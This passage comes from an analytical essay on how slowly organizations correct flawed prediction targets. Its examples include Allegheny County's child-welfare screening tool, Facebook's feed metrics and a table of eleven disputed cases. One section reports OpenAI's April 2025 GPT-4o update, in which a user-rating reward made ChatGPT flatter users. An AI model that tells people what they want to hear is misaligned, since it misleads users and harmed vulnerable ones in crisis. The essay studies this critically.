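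Vaithianathan and colleagues, who worked at universities in Auckland and California, wrote that "we have therefore restricted the model", which suggests that these outside developers chose the remaining target and the county accepted it. They also changed the inputs and the type of model, while the county introduced new rules for high and low scores, so the effects of dropping the target are hard to separate from those of the other changes.

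Removal is more serious than another phone call, but it is still a decision by officials rather than a record of harm. The developers acknowledged this concern and also checked the new scores against hospital visits. The table gives the odds of a visit for children with high-risk reports relative to other children, so 1 means no difference.

| Reason for hospital visit | All children | Black children | Non-Black children |
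|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1.73 | 1.41 | 1.89 |
| Injury classed as abusive | 1.46 | 1.23 | 1.60 |
| Cancer | 1.23 | 0.90 | 1.68 |

The developers included cancer because a score for abuse shouldn't predict it, and they concluded that the two had no strong link. That conclusion is fair for children overall, but among non-Black children the score's link with cancer was statistically significant and about as strong as its link with abusive injury. High-scoring children in this group may visit the hospital more, or be in worse health, for reasons unrelated to abuse. The score's link with abusive injury was weaker among Black children. Label-choice bias would produce this pattern, though other explanations are possible.

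### What the evaluations found

A Stanford team evaluated both versions for the county by comparing children before and after the county began using the tool. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019) reports mixed results for the first version. The share of children the county investigated did not rise, but more of those it investigated turned out to need further help. The county also opened cases for Black and white children at more similar rates than before. Repeat reports did not fall among children the county didn't investigate, and they rose slightly among those aged four to six, whose families no longer received an automatic home visit. Individual screeners became no more consistent, although the study could have detected only a very large change.

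That evaluation counted a repeat report within two months as a sign that the county had missed a chance to help. In the same month, April 2019, the county published the developers' argument that repeat reports are a poor sign of serious harm. An organization that drops a target should check whether its evaluators still use it.

In *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool for Allegheny County*, Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince (2023) compared about 20,000 children scored by the removal-only tool with about 31,000 from before the county had any tool. After adjusting for differences between the groups, they found that the county investigated 77% of the highest-risk children, up from 56%. Removals within 180 days of an investigation fell from 8.0% to 5.3%. But they also fell, from 4.4% to 2.9%, in cases where the tool played no direct part because the county had to investigate them anyway.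 Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince warn that they couldn't fully separate the tool's effect from changes in county policy, or tell what would have happened without the COVID-19 pandemic.

In their adjusted figures, the racial gap in investigations narrowed from 5.0 percentage points to 3.4, a change small enough to be due to chance. The county's summary, *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2024), lists this as a 32% reduction in the gap. In the raw figures, however, the gap roughly doubled. Before the tool, the county investigated 42.2% of white children and 49.0% of Black children in these reports. Afterwards, it investigated 43.2% and 56.6%.

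The two results differ partly because the adjusted figures compare children in the same score category. They can show whether screeners treat Black and white children with similar scores alike, but if the score exaggerates the risk for Black children, the adjustment hides the extra investigations that result. Other changes may also have widened the raw gap, such as a 2019 rule that led to more full investigations of families that already had an open case.

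### The ACLU's objections and the county's reply

In 2023 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG) published their own analysis of the tool. The ACLU's *How Policy Hidden in an Algorithm is Threatening Families* summarizes objections to the target, the inputs and the way screeners see the score.

The objection to the target is that the tool predicts the county's own behavior. If officials have removed children from some groups too readily, the model learns to rate similar families as risky.

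The ACLU criticized inputs that a family can never change, such as whether anyone in the household has ever been in the county jail. The county also has records of publicly funded mental health care but not of private care, so it knows more about poorer families. According to HRDAG (2023), the US Justice Department shared the concern that the tool was "forever flagging" parents with disabilities.

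The last objection concerns the use of the highest score in the household. Scores of 18 to 20 cover the top 15% of children. If siblings' scores were independent, a family with one child would have a 15% chance of reaching that range, and a family with three would have a chance of

1 − 0.85³ ≈ 39%.

Siblings' scores are probably similar, so the real difference is smaller, but the rule still makes larger families more likely to be labeled high risk. Using data from 2010 to 2014, the ACLU estimated that the tool would have labeled about 33% of Black households and 20% of other households high risk. These results are simulated and don't show what screeners did.

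The ACLU found that other designs could have reduced the disparity with no meaningful loss of accuracy, even by the developers' definition. The county could therefore address some of the objections and keep removals as the target. Accuracy would still be measured against past removals.

The ACLU said that neither the county nor the developers responded when it asked for comments on its paper. The closest thing to a public reply is a research review by the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024), which doesn't cite the paper. The department argues that the tool is reducing racial disparities. Apart from the Stanford work, the review's main evidence from Allegheny is a study by three researchers, two of whom had helped build the tool.

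The county also points out that investigators and caseworkers never see the score, so it can't directly affect their decision to remove a child. This is a useful safeguard, but the score does affect whom the county investigates, and an investigation can lead to removal. Future labels will therefore depend partly on past scores.

The county suggested showing screeners separate scores for several outcomes in the future. This would make the choice of target visible, but someone would still have to weigh the scores against each other. *Multi-Target Multiplicity* (2023) points out that if several targets each have merit, any combination of them is arguably reasonable too.

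In October 2026, Allegheny County still described its family screening tool as in use. The county Department of Human Services' *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* now says the score estimates the likelihood of "a child experiencing harm within two years". The 2024 review had described the target as removal by court order. A parent who reads only the new description would not learn that the model predicts what officials will do.

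### What holds a change back

A new target makes old scores hard to compare with new ones. To address this, Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince used the new model to score children from before the tool existed. Accuracy figures can also be hard to compare. The developers first reported an AUC of about 0.77 to 0.78 for the original tool and then 0.76 for its replacement, but the original figure was too high because siblings could appear in both the training and test data. An organization should keep the old inputs so that it can score past cases again.

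Rules that depend on the old score are another obstacle to changing a target. Dropping repeat reports didn't disable the tool's rule for recommending an automatic investigation, because the first version based that rule on the removal score. Changing a rule can take time even if the target stays the same. In late August 2019 the county approved a broader definition of low-risk calls, and the software began applying it two months later.

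Contracts could cause longer delays. If a hospital's contract pays a vendor according to how accurately its model predicts costs, the two would have to renegotiate before switching to a prediction of illness. Bonuses could also create resistance, because a manager whose pay depends on the number of comments has a reason to oppose a ranking that produces fewer of them. Both examples are hypothetical. The closest documented case to the second is Zuckerberg's condition for changes to Facebook's feed, which governed launch approvals rather than staff pay. A company could reduce the conflict over bonuses by removing the old metric from bonus plans before the test begins.

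The wait for outcomes is well documented in Allegheny. The developers trained the second version on reports from April 2010 to July 2014 and followed the children until July 2016, so even the latest cases had two full years of follow-up. By launch, the newest report in the data was more than four years old. The county already had its labels, because removal was one of the original targets. To predict an outcome that nobody had recorded, it would have to collect reports and then wait two more years. A shorter performance window would reduce the wait but miss later harm.

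### Withdrawing the model

An organization can also stop using a model without replacing it. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) reports that Oregon withdrew a child-welfare tool similar to the one in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, after critics of the Allegheny tool raised concerns about racial bias.

When an organization withdraws a model, staff still have to make the decision some other way, so the organization should compare the model with that alternative. Allegheny County says that before 2016 its screeners investigated almost half of the lowest-risk cases and dismissed a quarter of the highest-risk ones. But if "risk" here means the tool's own score, these figures show only that screeners disagreed with the tool.

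Wang and colleagues argue that many predictive tools should not be in use at all. They criticize systems that use machine learning to predict a person's future and then make decisions about that person. They examined eight such systems, including Allegheny's, for seven flaws, among them a mismatch between the target and the goal. They found at least partial evidence of every flaw in every system, though some of the evidence came from related systems or from their own analysis.

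They expect some mismatch in almost every system and argue that some goals have no single adequate target. An employer may want people who sell a lot, treat customers politely and help their colleagues, and a model trained on sales figures covers only part of this. Social scientists often work with imperfect proxies too, but usually to study groups. A tool that judges individuals can do more damage because each error affects a particular person.

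Wang and colleagues therefore want developers to justify a tool before using it, instead of leaving critics to prove that it does harm. If developers can't, the alternatives include simple published rules, a lottery among everyone who meets a minimum standard, and changes to the institution itself, such as making a scarce service available to everyone eligible. But they see little harm in a travel agency predicting who might want a vacation, and they accept that a flawed tool may be legitimate if every alternative, including having no tool, would cause other serious harms.

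The best reply is that call screeners, like judges, already make their own rough predictions, so a tool with a flawed target may still improve their decisions. Researchers can test this by giving staff the tool for some randomly chosen cases and comparing the results on a measure closer to the goal.

*Better Together* (2025) reports a randomized trial of an algorithm in child protection, using hospital records from across a state. Access to the algorithm reduced an index of harm to children by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046). It also cut the number of children in the worst 1% of the index by 60%, though the researchers had not registered this analysis in advance. The trial suggests that a predictive tool can protect children even if its target is imperfect. However, the average effect was small and only just statistically significant, and hospital records don't capture the distress of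 a needless investigation.

Anyone who makes this reply also concedes much of what Wang and colleagues ask for, because a trial is one way for a developer to justify a tool. Allegheny County decided against a randomized trial, mainly for practical reasons, and in 2024 it still listed evaluating the tool's effect on child safety as a future task.

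## How long revision took and what shortened it

Allegheny County used repeat reports as a target for 27 months before dropping them. Some of that time passed before anyone had evidence against the target, some before the people in charge accepted the evidence, and some while the developers built a replacement. These delays have different causes, so what shortens one may not shorten the others. For example, better surveys won't help a company whose chief executive already has the results and doesn't act on them.

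Let t₀ be the date of the target's first use and t₁ the date of the first evidence that it doesn't match the goal. Let t₂ be the date when somebody with the authority to change the target accepts that evidence, and t₃ the date when the correction reaches the people it affects. Then

revision delay = t₃ − t₀ = (t₁ − t₀) + (t₂ − t₁) + (t₃ − t₂),

or the wait for evidence, plus the wait for acceptance, plus the wait for the change. One of these can be negative. A patient group warned the NHS about the liver score's five-year limit in 2015, three years before the launch, so the wait for evidence was minus three years and the wait for acceptance was correspondingly longer.

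### Eleven disputed targets

The date of acceptance is the hardest to find, because organizations seldom announce that they have accepted a problem. The table uses the earliest known action suggesting that somebody in charge had accepted it, such as starting work on a replacement. A correction is full if the organization entirely stopped using the disputed target, and partial if it reduced the target's weight or kept it for some people or topics.

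| Disputed target | First use | First known evidence | Acceptance | Partial correction | Full correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks (YouTube) | Unknown | By 2011 | By 2012 | None known | 2012 |
| Medical costs (hospital care programs) | By 2015 | By October 2019 | 2019, in part | Unknown | Unknown |
| Banks' differing definitions of default (EU) | Unknown | Unknown | 2016 | Unknown | January 2021 |
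| Repeat reports (Allegheny County) | August 2016 | Unknown | Unknown | None known | November 2018 |
| New arrests (Pennsylvania) | Never; in a draft by April 2017 | 2017 or 2018, at hearings | By November 2018 | None known | November 2018, before use |
| Angry reactions at five points (Facebook) | 2017 | Warning in 2017; data in 2019 | 2020 | 2018 and 2020 | September 2020 |
| Meaningful social interactions (Facebook) | January 2018 | Summer 2018 | Spring 2020 for health and civic posts; August 2021 for politics | Spring 2020; July 2022 | None known |
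| Survival capped at five years (UK liver transplants) | March 2018 | 2015 | 2025 | None known | No date set in 2025 |
| Billed sepsis (Epic) | 2018 | June 2021 in public; unknown within Epic | By February 2021 | August 2022 | Not by August 2025 |
| New arrests (PATTERN) | Unknown; published July 2019 | Autumn 2019 | None known | None known | None known |
| User ratings (ChatGPT) | April 24, 2025 | Before launch | April 27, 2025 | April 27, 2025 | April 29, 2025 |

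Epic told Becker's Hospital Review that customers received the new model in August 2022, but Dutta and colleagues date the release to November. The correction was partial because more than 100 organizations were still using the old version three years later.

Facebook's July 2022 correction applied worldwide, but only to political content, which made up less than 3% of what people saw, according to Stepanov and Gupta.

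Even a full correction usually applies only to future decisions. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues, 2024) examines 40 algorithms that critics wanted withdrawn, 24 of which had been abandoned by at least one organization. Most owners who abandoned an algorithm already in use didn't revisit the decisions they had made with it. UK exam boards were an exception. After protests in 2020, they replaced the grades an algorithm had assigned with teachers' assessments.

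### Where the time went

Most of the known delay at Facebook was spent waiting for a revision to be accepted. Surveys showed the first signs of trouble within about six months of the 2018 change, but the company made the first partial fix more than two years after the change and began wider tests after about three and a half years. It ran those tests for almost 11 months before applying the result everywhere.

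Acceptance took even longer for the liver score, with ten years passing between the patient group's warning and the review that recommended a different kind of score. In European banking, by contrast, the long wait came after the decision. The regulator settled the new definition of default in 2016, and banks had more than four years to adopt it. Epic needed about 18 months to build and release its new model, after using the old target for roughly three years. Hospitals using Epic's model and Facebook users would both have waited years for an improvement, but once the companies had decided to act, engineering work was the main cause of delay only at Epic.

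### OpenAI's rollback of April 2025

The fastest correction in the table, to GPT-4o, took five days. GPT-4o was then the default model in ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot. OpenAI had released five major updates to the model in a year, mostly to change its personality and make it more helpful.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company trains such an update. The model writes answers to a prompt, the training software scores each answer on several reward signals, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals include whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. Training is designed to raise their weighted combination, a composite target much like the formula for a social media feed.

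The April update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's answers. A thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but people also tend to approve of answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened its primary reward, which had been limiting flattery.

OpenAI's accounts don't give the weights, but an invented example shows how this can happen. A user asks about a bad business plan, and the model can either point out the flaws or praise the plan:

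| Answer | Primary reward | User-rating reward | Total with ratings at 20% | Total with ratings at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points out the flaws | 8 | 4 | 7.2 | 6.8 |
| Praises the plan | 6 | 9 | 6.6 | 6.9 |

The flattering answer wins once user ratings count for more than 2/7 (about 29%) of the total. A team could raise their weight from 10% to 20%, see that the same answer still wins, and conclude that a slightly higher weight would be safe.

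#### The warning before launch

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times article based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, describes the decision to launch the update. Engineers had made many versions, and the company tested the handful with the best scores for intelligence and safety on some users. Users preferred the answers from a version known internally as HH and were more likely to come back the next day. This mattered because the rate of return had become an important measure at OpenAI.

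Specialists at the company also talk to each new model and judge how it behaves, which staff call a "vibe check". The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone said HH felt off because it flattered users and was too eager to keep the conversation going.

The two accounts differ on how specific this warning was. OpenAI wrote that nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear, during hands-on testing, and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the tone team had set up a Slack channel to discuss this problem. If the employees are right, OpenAI already had the evidence and only had to accept it. Either way, OpenAI's launch checks included no test for sycophancy, although its written guidelines for the model discouraged it. Its competitor Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022.

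OpenAI had to choose between good experimental results and the testers' impressions. It launched the model because users had liked it, and later said the decision was "the wrong call".

#### From launch to rollback

The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. Users immediately complained that ChatGPT was flattering them. By Sunday OpenAI had decided to withdraw the update. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation, which reduced the flattery without retraining. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

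OpenAI's explanation changed somewhat during the week. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on April 29, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. The longer account on May 2 described several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new reward based on user ratings and better use of ChatGPT's memory of past conversations. To confirm what that account called an early assessment, OpenAI would have to train the same update without the new reward and see whether the flattery disappeared. Neither account reports such a test.

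OpenAI also changed how it approves launches. Until then, the safety tests that could stop a release had mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. The company said it would now treat problems with personality, deception, reliability and false statements as reasons to block a launch, even when user experiments look good and the only evidence of a problem is a tester's judgment. It promised to add tests for sycophancy and, for some updates, an earlier trial with volunteers.

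#### Whether the new process worked

The rollback removed the new reward but left some of the flattery. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the restored version, from late March, was also too sycophantic, as OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged at the time. OpenAI kept it because it was better at math, science and coding than the version before. GPT-5, a less flattering default model, arrived in August, so the correction took more than four months from the March version.

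Psychiatrists at Stanford, working with the nonprofit Common Sense Media, found that GPT-5 recognized mental health problems better than GPT-4o and gave more specific advice, but missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. A laboratory at MIT found that GPT-5's performance in simulated mental health crises had improved significantly.

The new process may explain these results, but OpenAI also trained a new model and did other safety work in those months. A direct test would be whether the company held back another update that users liked and testers distrusted. OpenAI was still under pressure to raise usage. In October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included a 5% increase in daily users by the end of the year.

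### What brought evidence sooner

Facebook got its early evidence in 2018 because it was already asking users about their feeds. But a second outcome doesn't help if nobody compares it with the target. The maker of the medical-cost algorithm had patients' diagnoses but apparently didn't use them until outside researchers had found the bias.

Outsiders also produced the public evidence against Epic's model and much of the evidence against the liver score. They could do this because hospitals kept the scores alongside patients' records and one team built a calculator that let patients try different ages. Johnson and colleagues found that lack of access was a serious obstacle elsewhere, especially when officials ran an algorithm internally and critics couldn't feed it test cases. In Missouri, legal aid groups and researchers got around this by having home care nurses fill in assessments, which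 they used to estimate how a proposed algorithm would affect 1,200 patients. Access explains who could find a fault better than it explains how quickly they found it, since hospitals used the cost algorithm for at least four years before the study appeared.

The table better fits the explanation that revision was faster when people could see the harm. ChatGPT's users could see its flattery, but a patient who never gets a nurse's call may not know that a score exists. Johnson and colleagues likewise found that organizations withdrew consumer products faster than tools that officials used to judge people, often without those people's knowledge.

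OpenAI's two sycophantic versions of ChatGPT make an especially useful comparison because the company and the type of fault were the same. People were publicly mocking the later version's enthusiasm for a cereal cafe within a weekend, but the worst effects of the earlier version happened in private. Altman and other leaders had received puzzling emails in March from people who believed ChatGPT was revealing the mysteries of the universe, but OpenAI wasn't yet searching conversations for signs of distress. The Times later found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises while talking to ChatGPT, three of whom died. The more serious harm took longer to correct, so the speed of correction seems to have depended more on how visible the harm was than on how severe it was.

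### What persuaded the people in charge

In several cases the company acted before the critical work was published, which doesn't fit the popular explanation that publication speeds up revision. Epic began work on its new model four months before the Michigan study appeared. Facebook announced its wider tests in August 2021, a month before Hagey and Horwitz published their investigation. They connect the tests to user surveys and to criticism of the company after the riot at the US Capitol that January. The maker of the medical-cost algorithm confirmed the bias before the study came out, although it knew that the researchers had finished their analysis. The liver score fits the explanation best, since the review came after its critics went public in 2023, but it still took until 2025.

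Stronger evidence that publication shortens revision comes from a case outside the table. The Gender Shades audit tested products from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii that predict a person's gender from a photo, and found many more errors for darker-skinned women than for lighter-skinned men. The researchers sent the results to the companies in December 2017 and publicly named the companies two months later. Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 (*Actionable Auditing*, 2019).

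By then all three companies had released new versions, IBM after 66 days and the other two after about 190. Their error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Two companies that the first audit hadn't tested, Amazon and Kairos, still misclassified 31.4% and 22.5% of these women. This comparison supports the idea that naming a company prompts it to act, but doesn't prove it, because Raji and Buolamwini had no earlier results for Amazon and Kairos and couldn't compare rates of improvement.

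The audit also concerned accuracy rather than the choice of target. Everyone could agree which answers were wrong by the products' own standard, and fixing them reduced the overall error rate. A new target often makes a system look worse on the old measure. The hospital models trained to predict chronic conditions, for example, looked worse when the researchers judged them by spending. A company that would quickly fix an embarrassing error rate may therefore still resist changing a target.

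News coverage can speed up a decision. Johnson and colleagues report that Oregon dropped its child-welfare tool two weeks after an Associated Press story, ending a four-year pilot. A US senator had contacted the agency about racial bias straight after the story. *AI auditing* (2024), a review of audits by different kinds of auditor, rates the impact of journalists' audits as high, with effects including new laws and changes in company policy. By contrast, Facebook promised changes to its advertising system after a civil rights audit it had commissioned, but the review found no information on whether the company had made them.

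When an organization won't accept the evidence, a court can order a change, but Johnson and colleagues found that this took much longer, often several years. After an algorithm cut people's home care in Idaho, their lawyers spent 2,000 hours and more than $40,000 on experts before reaching a settlement.

A reviewer who can block a launch might avoid the wait. The closest example is Pennsylvania, where the legislature could reject the final version. But the witnesses who objected to the use of arrests had no veto, and the Justice Department kept PATTERN's targets after hearing similar objections. At OpenAI, the testers could warn but couldn't stop the launch. The power to block can also keep a poor target in place, as Zuckerberg's condition for changes to the feed did.

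Scheduled reviews did little to revise the targets in the table. Neither PATTERN's yearly reviews nor the NHS's monitoring of liver transplants examined whether the system's target was the right one to predict.

### What made the change itself quick

OpenAI could restore the old model in a day because it had kept a working version and controlled the software everyone used. Epic and Allegheny County's developers each had to train a new model, and Epic also had to persuade each customer to switch.

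Revision can take even longer when other people depend on a system. Johnson and colleagues found that chatbots and other stand-alone products were much easier to withdraw than algorithms built into a bureaucracy. When courts struck down tools that assessed people's eligibility for care, officials scrambled to find another process, such as training human assessors. Maintaining a backup procedure would shorten the wait for a replacement, though it costs money.

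Even a change that is easy to make can take years. Facebook took about three years to cut the weight of the angry reaction to zero, although the weight is a single number. Being able to undo a change easily shortens the wait for it, but has little effect while managers still disagree about whether to make it.

### How far these cases can be trusted

The cases in the table are mostly famous failures, because journalists, researchers and courts leave documents behind when they investigate one, so they are not a random sample. Johnson and colleagues' sample isn't random either, because they chose cases partly for having enough public information to build a timeline. Their finding that publicity led to faster action may therefore reflect which cases became public. They also suspect that owners had unannounced reasons, such as pressure from shareholders.

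The table leaves out most corrections that were made privately. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) notes that developers often fix problems found in a thorough pre-launch audit before anyone outside hears of them. We know about the abandoned celiac disease model only because researchers happened to interview a member of the team. If many organizations correct their targets quickly and privately, the typical delay could be much shorter than the table indicates. There may also be poor targets that nobody has noticed yet, and their delays are still growing.

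Some of the dates are also later than the events they mark. A study is usually published months after its authors saw the result, and an employee may have noticed the fault long before that. These delays make the wait for evidence look longer than it was and the wait for acceptance look shorter.

Eleven cases are also too few to separate causes that occur together. OpenAI faced visible harm, angry customers and competitors, and it had an earlier version ready to restore. The liver service had none of these to the same degree. Any one of them might explain most of the difference between OpenAI's five days and the liver service's more than seven years.
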